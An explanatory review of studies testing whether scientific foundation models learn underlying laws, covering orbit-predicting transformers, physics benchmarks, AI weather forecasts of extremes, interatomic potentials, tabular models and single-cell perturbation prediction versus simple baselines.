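By this formula, keeping the map equally good with twice as many bins takes about 2.2 times as much data. Using fewer bins improves the map but makes the positions less precise.

The alternative to bins is to use the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried that and found that bins worked better. The reply suggests this is because small errors build up when a model forecasts many steps from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Bins limit this build-up because every prediction has to land in one of them. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so the model learned to cope with slightly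 wrong inputs. With a well-chosen amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than bins at every dataset size they tried.

Even then, Newton's law did not appear. It took one more change, to the *context*, the number of past positions the model can use. Newton's law needs only two. For a short time step Δt,

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\vec r_t$ is the position at step t and $\vec a_t$ the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the star. Liu and colleagues trained models with different contexts and used linear probes to look for force and for the parameters of an ellipse, such as its length and width. These are the approximate R² values:

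| Quantity read from the model | Context of 2 steps | Context of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Parameters of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a context of two steps, the model appears to use the force to predict the next position, while with 100 it appears to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler would have done. The model with the longer context also predicted better. Many points can determine an ellipse accurately even if each is slightly off, whereas an error in one of only two positions directly affects the next prediction.

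In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post on the paper, Liu concludes that world models are not unique. People, for example, can catch a ball without solving equations of motion. If the only task is to predict the motion of planets on elliptical orbits, several internal models do equally well, so nothing in the task favours Newton's.

### What the two studies establish

The reply does show that the original result was partly specific to one model design. Vafa and colleagues tested five designs on the walker and Othello, but all their orbit results came from transformers with binned coordinates. They also mention that an earlier group had recovered the law of gravity from orbits using a graph neural network with Newton's laws of motion built in. Failure with one kind of model on one kind of data doesn't show that foundation models in general can't find physical laws.

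It is less clear how far the reply solves the original problem. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they knew Newton's law needs two, and they probed for force because they knew force was the answer. They acknowledge the second point as a limitation. Someone studying an unknown system would probably pick the context length that predicts best, which here is 100 steps and leads to the ellipse rather than force.

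They also made the problem easier by giving every star in their orbit data the same gravitational pull, so two positions determine the next one. In the original data, the stars range from half to five times the mass of the sun. Two positions give a planet's place and velocity but not how hard its star pulls. A model would need at least a third position to work that out, so the two-step recipe can't be applied to the original data without changes.

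Then there is the matter of what a readable force proves. The equation above can be turned round to give the acceleration from three successive positions:

$$\vec a_t \approx \frac{\vec r_{t+1} - 2\vec r_t + \vec r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

A model that receives two positions and predicts the third accurately has all the ingredients, and a linear probe is free to combine them. So when the time steps are short, accurate prediction from two positions already goes most of the way to a readable force. (Not all of the way to the result, admittedly: the models with the longer context predicted better, yet force was harder to read from them.)

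Vafa and colleagues set a harder test by checking whether the model would use the state when it had to learn something new from a few examples. Reading a quantity from a network doesn't show that the network relies on it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) illustrate this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* with a simulated pole balanced on a cart. They gave a controller an exact description of the state but added noise to its rule for how the state changes. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the predictions of motion got worse, and the controller's performance fell with them.

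The difference between Kepler and Newton would matter if, say, a rocket nudged a planet onto a new orbit. A model that computes force could predict the new orbit from two positions after the nudge. A model that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one for some time. Liu and colleagues speculate that models that have learned the mechanism will do better in such unfamiliar situations. The decisive experiment would test whether the force can be read out of a model, and then whether it helps that same model on new tasks and after a nudge.

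### Later experiments

The closest follow-up so far is *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, by Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026). They kept the 7,000 bins and nearly the same transformer, but trained on 100,000 systems of one planet and one star with varying masses. Some versions also had to output the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved their forecasts, even though the forecasts didn't use the extra output. So the bins alone don't prevent a model from benefiting from physics, though in this case people supplied it.

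Christou and colleagues also retrained their models on 25 correct forces per orbit and then changed the shape of the orbit or the mass of the star. Models learned forces better when their internal description of each planet had been trained to change consistently over time, and some of the gain in predicting the force's direction remained after these changes. However, direction is easier to predict than strength, because the force always points towards the star, whatever the law for its strength. They also warn that a better estimate of acceleration does not automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

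Two other studies suggest that the failure extends beyond planets and that modest changes can sometimes repair it. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) uses grids of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and its number of black neighbours. The model sees eight frames produced by a rule that was not in its training data and must generate the next eight. A standard image network got 96.3% of the cells right but completed only 18.9% of the sequences without an error. A small transformer's score rose from 25.8% to 99.9% when each cell's token also carried the cell's neighbourhood in the previous frame. Making the transformer bigger did not achieve the same result, as the three larger versions scored 86%, 37% and 53%. Because the rules were new, this is a better test of transfer than a probe. But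 the designers again knew which information determined the answer, in this case a cell's neighbours one frame earlier.

*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) offers a remedy that relies less on such knowledge. Its simplest worlds have 1,024 states and two actions that undo each other, like a step left and a step right. If a model has seen that "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, it could infer that "right" leads from 1 to 2. Models that saw every intermediate state during training almost never made this inference. The researchers then used the same paths but hid the intermediate states from the input, so that the model had to combine actions internally. Accuracy averaged 96% across this and two other kinds of constraint, against under 1% for ordinary training. The researchers did not give the models the constraints. The method failed on one kind of constraint,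 in which repeating a single action several times leads back to the start. Still, it shows that the training goal can be at fault, and not only the network's design.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a pendulum. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six video generators to show a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake, using a training objective that included no physics. The lamp's true period is 7.1% longer for 60-degree swings than for 10-degree swings. Such nonlinear effects made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos, yet five of the six models reproduced the longer period when first shown two seconds of swinging. Those two seconds are 48 frames, so a model's context does not always have to be limited to two steps for it to get this kind of behaviour right.

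Most of these models failed when given only a single frame of the lamp released at 60 degrees. One left the lamp hanging motionless in mid-air, but made it swing correctly when given two seconds of preceding video. Li and colleagues conclude that a wrong video can come from a wrong estimate of the state, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model hasn't learned the law. Poor force predictions don't necessarily mean that either.

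A model could predict the correct period either by computing a restoring force or by continuing a familiar type of curve, the same problem as with Kepler and Newton. In one relevant test, Li and colleagues halved, replaced or stopped the shaking halfway through a video, changes unlike anything in the training records. The most accurate model, Wan, closely followed 60 of the 63 interventions. Continuing the earlier motion would have failed on all of them.

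## Do physics and weather models work outside the conditions they were trained on?

A partial differential equation describes how a quantity spread over space changes with time, such as the temperature of a metal plate or the pressure of the atmosphere. For ripples on shallow water, the height h of the surface approximately obeys the wave equation,

$$\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial t^2} = c^2\left(\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial y^2}\right),$$

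where c is the speed of the waves. The equation is the same for one ripple as for five crossing ones, and it doesn't depend on how often a camera takes a picture. The planetary-orbit experiments showed that a model can predict well in familiar conditions without having learned the law. Other experiments measure how much accuracy models lose when the conditions change.

### Waves, chemicals and swirling flows

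*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, PhysBiasBench, to test this. It covers eight kinds of dynamics, including waves, reacting chemicals and swirling fluids. For each kind, it varies the complexity of the starting state (for waves, one to five bumps on the surface) and the time gap between the frames a model receives. Both variables have five levels, which gives 25 test conditions. The training data contained only three of these conditions: simple starts with short gaps, medium starts with medium gaps, and complex starts with long gaps. It left out the lowest and highest levels of both variables.

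The researchers tested five network designs, each in four versions. One version was trained from scratch, and the other three were pretrained models of different sizes, fine-tuned on the benchmark. The researchers used three training mixtures, weighted towards simple cases, complex cases or neither. Each model received five frames and predicted the next ten, then another five beyond the length used in training.

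In the hardest conditions, the error was about 7 to 8 times as large as in the familiar ones. An unfamiliar time gap usually increased the error more than an unfamiliar starting state did, with a median increase of 1.9 times compared with 1.3. For waves, the error grew about ninefold with both the longest and the shortest gap. The increase with the shortest gap is more surprising because less happens between frames. The five input frames also show how far the waves travel between frames, so a model could in principle infer the gap.

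The training data may have contained a shortcut. Complex starts always came with long gaps, so a model could infer the gap from the number of bumps without measuring any motion. Chu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that unseen combinations of familiar levels, such as a simple start with a long gap, already raised the error by a factor of about 2.6 on average.

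These multiples can mislead, because each compares a model with its own performance in familiar conditions. On the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a spreading population, the median error in familiar conditions was 1.1% of the size of the true values, so a modest loss of accuracy produces a large ratio. Averaged over all dynamics, the error less than doubled, from 22.5% in familiar conditions to 42.8% with unfamiliar time gaps. But 22.5% is not a small error. The worst model had an error of 133% on waves in familiar conditions, higher than the 100% error from predicting a flat surface.

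None of the usual remedies worked reliably. Training on more complex cases instead of simple ones reduced the average error with unfamiliar gaps only from 43.6% to 42.4%. When Chu and colleagues compared models of the same size, pretraining made results worse in 37.5% of the 40 pairs of network design and equation. For one design, Poseidon, pretraining cut the error on a decaying flow by 38% but roughly tripled the error on the Fisher–KPP equation. Making pretrained models larger helped more often than it hurt. The largest of the three sizes was the best in 23 of the 40 pairs, but larger models were worse than the small one in 25.0% of comparisons. These results come from small simulations, on grids of 64 by 64 points, and larger models with broader pretraining might behave differently.

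### When each forecast feeds the next

As with the planetary orbits, small errors build up when a model forecasts many steps from its own predictions. As a rough description, suppose that every step adds a new error ε and multiplies the existing error by a factor λ. After n steps the total error is

$$e_n = \varepsilon\,(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^{n-1}).$$

If each step multiplies the existing error by λ and adds 1%, the error after 15 steps is about 5% for λ = 0.8, 15% for λ = 1 and 72% for λ = 1.2. λ depends partly on the system, since friction damps small disturbances and chaos enlarges them, and partly on the model. After a few steps, the model's own errors cause a distribution shift, because they leave distortions in its inputs that no training example had.

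In PhysBiasBench, the DPOT design had the lowest average error on the first frame, at 1.9%, but its average error over ten frames was 4.3 times as high. Poseidon started at 7.2%, but its error grew by a factor of only 2.1. For one version of a third design, MORPH, the error on waves at the fifteenth frame was 76 times the first-frame error. Across all models and dynamics, first-frame error correlated strongly with average error over ten frames (rank correlation 0.86) but hardly at all with the growth factor (0.04), so a model intended for long forecasts has to be tested on long forecasts.

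Weather models show the same problem with a twist. Pangu-Weather, an AI model, consists of four separate networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, ran each network on its own. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0 days. ("Useful" means that the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal weather stayed above 0.6.)

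Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the contents of the training data matter more than the number of steps, even though the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps to cover a day. Data at short intervals include fast, small-scale motions, where errors grow fastest. The researchers tested this on Lorenz 96, a standard simplified model of the atmosphere, using 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on coarse data, with only the slow variables and long steps, forecast the slow variables well. Networks trained on complete data had errors about seven times larger. The number of steps alone can't explain this, because networks trained only on the slow variables largely kept their slow error growth even when they took the smallest steps.

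The networks with the complete data forecast worse but behaved more like the real system. They showed something close to the butterfly effect, in which smaller disturbances grow faster, so each further improvement in measurement helps less. Ordinary AI weather models lack this effect because small disturbances grow in them at the same rate whatever their size. These models can even learn to run the weather backwards, with useful skill up to 6.5 days into the past, whereas the equations of a system with friction diverge almost at once when a computer solves them in reverse.

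An AI model can forecast large-scale weather well partly because its training data leave out some of the physics. It learns the average effect of the small motions without their rapid error growth, which helps in forecasts a few days ahead. Hassanzadeh and colleagues see this omission as a likely defect in long climate simulations, and say it might also contribute to failures on unprecedented storms.

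### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Numerical weather models solve equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture. AI weather models instead learn from records of past weather, most often from ERA5, a global reconstruction that combines observations with a numerical model. Most of them only forecast weather, so the term "foundation model" fits them loosely, but the weather models that are called foundation models mostly learn the same way.

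*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the cleanest test of how such a model handles unprecedented events. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. To create gray swans, the researchers retrained a model called FourCastNet after deleting every moment between 1979 and 2015 when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centre, so this removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5. They then tested the model on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

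The deletion removed a quarter of the training data, so a control version lost the same amount of data but kept all the strong storms. The control forecast the Category 5 storms about as well as a version trained on everything, though both made the storms somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms failed badly, forecasting pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

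A warning service that relied on the version trained without strong storms would have underestimated Hurricane Lee in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the two better versions reached Category 5, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering to a moderate Category 3, and nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was unreliable. The usual scores would not have revealed the problem either, because all three versions were about equally accurate on global weather and on weaker storms, and the version trained without strong storms also predicted the paths of the strong ones well.

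Some knowledge did transfer between ocean basins. Sun and colleagues trained one version without strong storms in the western Pacific and another without those in the North Atlantic. Both predicted that Category 5 storms in the missing basin would intensify, and for many of them predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. In 3 of 13 Pacific storms, the version without Pacific examples did as well as the one trained on everything. Strong storms outside the tropics have equally low pressures and were in all the training sets, but they didn't help the model predict strong tropical cyclones. They get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released by condensing water vapour. The model seems to have drawn on storms with similar dynamics elsewhere, not on a general rule about low pressure.

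The experiment also included a direct check on the physics. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds around a cyclone should approximately satisfy

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV,$$

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the speed of the wind around it, g the strength of gravity and f a term for the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 satisfied this balance. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts did not, even those from the version trained on everything, which predicted the strength of the storms fairly well. The researchers conclude that the missing examples, and not the missing balance, were the main reason for the failure.

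FourCastNet is one of the older AI weather models, and Sun and colleagues chose it because training 25 copies of a newer one would have cost too much. They expect newer models to share the weakness because those models learn in the same way. None of the studies discussed here repeated the deletion experiment on current models.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Another approach is to test the models on real record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution numerical forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. It uses every case in 2020 in which a place on land was hotter, colder or windier than in the same calendar month of any year from 1979 to 2017. Counting each grid cell and time separately, there were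 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

Over the whole year, all three AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly every forecast length, and all but Pangu-Weather had smaller temperature errors. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at nearly every length. The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the predictions had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Repeating the analysis for 2018 gave the same pattern.

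Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that this comparison is between two different kinds of forecast. The three AI models were trained to minimise squared or similar errors, which pushes their forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that a place with a record of 38°C has a 30% chance of reaching 40°C on Thursday and a 70% chance of reaching 34°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 35.8°C, which is below the record despite the 30% chance of breaking it. HRES is a single simulation, so it would forecast a temperature near either 34°C or 40°C. This gives HRES an unfair advantage if we look only at days when the record was broken.

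Averaging can also produce the apparent soft cap, because the further an outcome lies above the record, the further it tends to lie above the average of the possible outcomes. But two of Zhang and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. The gap between HRES and the AI models was largest for the shortest forecasts, which have the least uncertainty to average over. And when they shifted the forecasts up or down to change the balance between missed records and false alarms, HRES still did better than each of the three AI models. Wessel and colleagues cite two studies in which older AI models, after statistical correction, provided more information about extremes than their numerical counterpart, so it remains disputed whether AI models provide less.

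For newer models there is a fairer test. *Probabilistic* models produce an ensemble, a set of different possible futures, instead of one average. Zhang and colleagues predicted that these would probably have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them, Google's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's numerical ensemble on heat records in 2022. They used the Brier score,

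$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability of a record and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Unlike a test restricted to record days, this score also penalises false alarms. Here are the results, the first column for forecasts three days ahead and the second for forecasts from half a day to five days ahead:

| Forecast system | Improvement in Brier score over the raw numerical ensemble | Records above every member of the ensemble |
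|---|---|---|
| Numerical ensemble, raw | – | 39–45% |
| Numerical ensemble, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The AI models performed best, but the second row shows that part of their advantage came from a flaw in the raw numerical ensemble that weather services already know how to correct. The raw ensemble's range of forecasts is too narrow, especially on the warm side. A simple statistical correction based on past forecasts made it miss about as few records as the AI models did. The rest of the AI models' advantage remained after the correction.

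The choice of "true" temperatures also affects the ranking. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022, and ECMWF's operational analysis, which the main comparison used as the truth, contains 795,818. Only 317,268 appear in both. Measured against ERA5, the AI models lost much of their lead, and their three-day forecasts had worse Brier scores for records than the numerical ensemble's. Measured against data from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models were ahead again, with improvements of 7% to 19%. The station comparison is probably the most trustworthy of the three, though it covers only one year and only temperature.

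These results conflict less with the cyclone experiment than they seem to, because a record in one place is often unremarkable in another. For example, 40°C is extraordinary in London but ordinary in much of Spain. A model that can apply what it learned in one place to another, as FourCastNet did between ocean basins, may handle a local record without extrapolating. Zhang and colleagues mention GraphCast's good forecast of Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall as a possible example. Some of the 2022 temperatures may also have had precedents in the more recent data that developers used to fine-tune the newer models. The storms deleted in the cyclone experiment, by contrast, had no equivalent anywhere in the tropics. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out a limit on extrapolation, but the results do show that any such limit did not make the AI forecasts of heat in 2022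 worse than the numerical ones.

Newer models have also improved on cyclones, but unevenly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested probabilistic models on 178 cyclones. For the 2025 season, WeatherNext 2 forecast the storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. But its peak winds were too weak for the first part of the forecast, while those of ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. Cyclones in ERA5 are also too weak, and the AI models' storms resembled them even after fine-tuning on sharper data. The models may have learned this bias from the data, which would be a fault in the data more than a failure to extrapolate.

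The models reproduced the relation between wind and central pressure better than they reproduced the winds themselves. Stronger winds should go with lower central pressure, and the rank correlation between the two was −0.83 in WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 in the operational version of GenCast (the model behind WeatherGen), compared with −0.88 in the reference data. This correlation is a much looser requirement than the wind balance that FourCastNet failed to satisfy, so it doesn't show that the newer models would satisfy that balance.

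AI models don't always predict a storm's position better, either. In another 2026 benchmark that Chalumeau and colleagues discuss, an American numerical ensemble predicted storm tracks more accurately than the AI ensembles. A model that is good on average can also have trouble with rare tracks. Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than numerical models overall between 2020 and 2024 but did worse on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

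### Atoms pushed out of place

Materials scientists have found a similar gap in the data that is much easier to repair. To simulate a material, they need the force on every atom. A learned *interatomic potential* predicts the atoms' energy E from their positions, and the force along any direction x is then F = −∂E/∂x. "Universal" potentials learn from many different materials, so researchers can use them as they are or fine-tune them.

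Most of the training examples show atoms close to their resting positions. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (Persson, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) reports that three universal potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, predicted energies and forces that were too low when atoms were farther from those positions. The errors appeared at surfaces, around defects, along the paths of moving ions and in other high-energy arrangements, and the predicted materials were too soft.

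Even a modest error of this kind can have a large effect. An ion moves through a solid by jumping over energy barriers, and the jump rate depends exponentially on the barrier height $E$, as $e^{-E/k_BT}$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. If the true barrier is 0.5 electronvolts and a potential predicts 0.4, the simulated ion would jump almost 50 times too often at room temperature, and a battery designer could mistake a poor conductor for an excellent one.

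Yet Persson, Ceder and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a single additional data point could effectively correct the softening. This works because the error is systematic. For example, a spring has the energy $E = \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, and if a model has learned a stiffness k that is 20% too low, every force it predicts is also 20% too low. One correct force is then enough to calculate the correction for all the others. Correcting an error that varied irregularly from one arrangement of atoms to the next would take many more examples.

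*Fine-Tuning Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Liu, Zeng and Luo, 2025) likewise reports that fine-tuning improved accuracy outside the training distribution. However, researchers often use the universal potential itself to generate the atomic arrangements for fine-tuning, so its softness affects which arrangements they collect. To avoid this, they can fine-tune in rounds, using each improved model to generate the data for the next. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares this procedure with the simpler one.

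### Tables of measurements

Much scientific data comes in tables of numbers. A *tabular foundation model* learns to fill in missing entries in many tables, and can then predict a column of a new table without further training. Many of these models learn from artificial tables that developers generate with random structural causal models, so their training data contain causal mechanisms, but none taken from physics.

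*Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) tested four tabular foundation models on data from 316 physical equations. The test points came either from the same range as the training points or from a surrounding region twice as wide. In both settings, the tabular models predicted better overall than six conventional methods, even after the researchers tuned those methods. The differences shrank outside the training range because all the methods began to fail in similar ways.

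A damped oscillator, such as a weight bouncing on a spring until friction stops it, shows the failure clearly. The models received 200 exact measurements and reproduced the oscillation well wherever they had data. Just beyond the last measurement, their predictions stopped oscillating and flattened out within about half a period. The predictions settled near the weight's true resting position, so they gave a fair estimate of where it finally stops but not of where it is one bounce later.

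Tenachi and colleagues also looked for any use of physical units, which can greatly simplify a problem. For small pendulum swings, units alone determine the formula for the period except for the factor 2π, because $\sqrt{L/g}$ is the only combination of length and gravity with units of seconds. For a wide swing, units leave one unknown function of the angle, which is much easier to learn than a function of length, gravity and angle together.

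Tabular models receive numbers without units, so they would have to discover such simplifications from the data. Tenachi and colleagues found no evidence that they do. The models' errors depended on how many columns a table had, and hardly at all on how many independent unit-free combinations those columns could form. One model, TabPFN-3, had its largest lead on the 26 equations that units determine up to a constant, but all 26 are simple products of powers, which are probably easier to learn anyway.

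## Can models of the cell predict what happens when a gene is changed?

Biologists have no equation against which to check a model of a cell, as physicists have for waves. A cell's thousands of genes influence one another along pathways that nobody has fully mapped. Biologists can switch off a gene and measure what happens, but they can't afford to do this for every gene in every type of cell. Testing every combination is even less feasible, since 20,000 genes make about 200 million pairs. A model that predicted the results of experiments nobody has done would therefore be very valuable.

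### From gene counts to a simulated experiment

When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA. *Single-cell RNA sequencing* counts these copies in each cell and produces a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. Most entries are zero, partly because the method misses many RNA molecules. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) reports that one public database, CZ CELLxGENE Discover, holds measurements of more than 150 million cells. Large atlases like this mostly record cells as researchers found them in tissue samples.

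*Single-cell foundation models* learn from such atlases. Two of the best known, scGPT and Geneformer, process a cell much as a language model processes a sentence, with genes in place of words. Geneformer receives a list of the cell's genes in order of activity, while scGPT receives each gene with a rough level of activity. In pretraining, developers typically hide 10% to 30% of the genes and adjust the model until it can fill them in from the rest (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*). A model that does this well has learned which genes tend to be active together.

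To simulate switching off a gene, a researcher takes the record of an unaltered cell, sets the gene's activity to zero or deletes the gene, and runs the model on the altered record. The predicted effect is the difference between this output and the output for the unaltered cell. Simulated deletions in one such model, Geneformer, suggested treatment targets for a heart muscle disease, and Cai and colleagues report that later experiments supported those targets.

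Still, the researcher is asking about an intervention, do(gene = 0), while pretraining rewarded the model for predicting what cells look like when the gene happens to be off. The two gene systems from earlier show the difference. In both, Y is on in 10% of cells where X is off, so a model that had learned the records perfectly would predict 10% after a simulated deletion of X. That is correct for system A, where X controls Y, but in system B, where a hidden regulator controls both genes, Y would stay on in half the cells. Cai and colleagues note that none of the usual training goals directly rewards learning cause and effect.

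Fine-tuning can supply the missing interventions. In a *Perturb-seq* experiment, biologists use CRISPR to silence or boost chosen genes, which differ from cell to cell, and then sequence the cells. Each change is called a *perturbation*. Sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after a perturbation. Instead, they compare perturbed cells with a separate group of unaltered *control* cells. They can then test whether a model fine-tuned on these data predicts the effects of perturbations it was not trained on.

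### Simple baselines that deep models did not beat

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, Geneformer, scBERT and UCE) and two other deep learning models (GEARS and CPA). Geneformer, scBERT and UCE were not designed to predict the effects of changing a gene, so the researchers added a linear step that turned each model's description of a cell into gene activity.

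The first test was about pairs of genes. An earlier experiment had boosted 100 genes one at a time, and 124 pairs, in a line of leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. Their main competitor was the *additive baseline*, which adds up the two separate effects:

$$\hat y_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0.$$

Here $y_0$ is a gene's average activity in control cells, $y_A$ its activity after boosting gene A and $y_B$ its activity after boosting gene B, all on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a third gene has an activity of 4.0 in control cells, 5.0 after boosting A and 4.5 after boosting B. The separate effects are +1.0 and +0.5, so the baseline predicts a change of +1.5, to 5.5, when both are boosted. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline, even though it uses no data on pairs of boosted genes.

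By definition, the additive baseline can't predict an *interaction*, where the joint effect differs from the sum. If the change in the example turned out to be +0.7, the two perturbations would partly cancel ("buffering"). If it turned out to be +2.5, they would reinforce each other ("synergy"). None of the models was better at finding interactions than a baseline that always predicts no change from the control cells, which amounts to predicting that strong effects always buffer each other.

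The models made similar predictions, mostly of buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and correct predictions of synergy were even rarer. Two haemoglobin genes were often at the top of the lists of predicted interactions because most of the models predicted almost no change in their expression, although single perturbations affected it strongly. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary with the perturbation.

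The second test used genes that were not perturbed in the training data, so there were no separate effects to add. The *average-response baseline* predicts the mean over all the training perturbations. If there were only three, and they changed a gene's activity by −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, it would predict a change of −0.4 in that gene for every new perturbation. A slightly more complex baseline is a linear model that describes each gene and each perturbation by ten numbers. None of the deep models tested consistently beat either baseline.

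Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then tested what pretraining had contributed. They gave the linear model gene descriptions taken from scGPT and scFoundation, which had learned from atlases of millions of cells. The linear model now beat the average response, but it didn't consistently beat a version that used descriptions learned from the small training dataset. A linear model with descriptions from perturbation experiments in another cell line beat everything else. So a modest number of past interventions helped more than a huge number of observations, as the causal hierarchy theorem might lead one to expect. But the task was also easier, because somebody had already made the same perturbation in the other cell line.

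The benchmark used only four datasets. They came from a kind of cell line that Geneformer's developers had excluded from its training data because such cells carry many mutations. But the researchers asked the developers of all the models to check the benchmark code, so a simple mistake in running the models is less likely.

Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at the drug company Pfizer, reached a similar result in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. They trained scGPT and GEARS ten times on each of three datasets and measured how well the predicted *changes* in gene activity correlated with the real ones. The correlation for the average response was 0.07 higher than for GEARS and 0.10 higher than for scGPT. On only the 20 genes that changed most, scGPT scored 0.04 higher than the average response, but that difference is small enough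 that it could be due to chance.

Wong and colleagues then added to the baseline the fact that silencing a gene reduces that gene's own activity. Their "CRISPR-informed" average sets the target gene's activity to zero in experiments that silence genes, and to twice its average in experiments that boost them. It outperformed both deep models. The average is hard to beat because cells with one silenced gene look much like cells with another. They also found that a popular version of one dataset labelled some perturbed cells as controls, so anyone who used it was measuring changes from the wrong starting point.

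### How the choice of metric changes the result

Many early papers reported nearly perfect scores for the same kind of model. To see how this can happen, suppose that four genes have activity levels of 10, 8, 3 and 1 in control cells, and 10, 8, 2 and 2 after a perturbation. The two sets of levels have a correlation of 0.98, so a model that predicts no change gets a nearly perfect score. A model that predicts 10, 8, 4 and 0 gets the direction of both changes wrong and still scores 0.93. The correlation is high mostly because some genes are far more active than others in any cell.

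Subtracting the control levels first removes this effect. The true changes are 0, 0, −1 and +1, and the second model's predicted changes are 0, 0, +1 and −1, so their correlation is −1.

*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 13 methods, 25 datasets and 24 metrics. Correlations between predicted and measured gene activity exceeded 0.95 on most datasets and were highest for weak perturbations, because those cells hardly differed from controls. Correlations between predicted and measured changes in activity were highest for strong perturbations. In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026), every model also approximated the overall activity of perturbed cells, but the correlations for the changes were modest.

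But a model can score well on correlating changes by predicting the average response for every gene, which requires no information about the gene in question. A *rank* score is a stricter test. For each perturbation, it sorts the model's predictions for all perturbations by their similarity to the real outcome and records how far down the list the right one comes. A score of 0 is perfect, and random guessing would score 0.5.

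| Metric | Predicting no change | Predicting the average response |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of activity levels | Usually very high | Usually very high |
| Correlation of changes | Undefined | High if perturbations have similar effects |
| Rank among all perturbations | Chance level | Chance level |

Defenders of deep learning reply that common metrics are flawed. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that these metrics reward "degenerate averages" and so make uninformative methods look good. It proposes calibrated metrics that account for which genes a perturbation changes, and a training objective that penalises a model for making the same prediction for every perturbation. *Deep learning-based genetic perturbation models do outperform uninformative baselines* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by using metrics that are well calibrated. *AmbiModBench* (2026), which cites that paper,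 is a benchmark for the part of each response that is specific to the perturbation.

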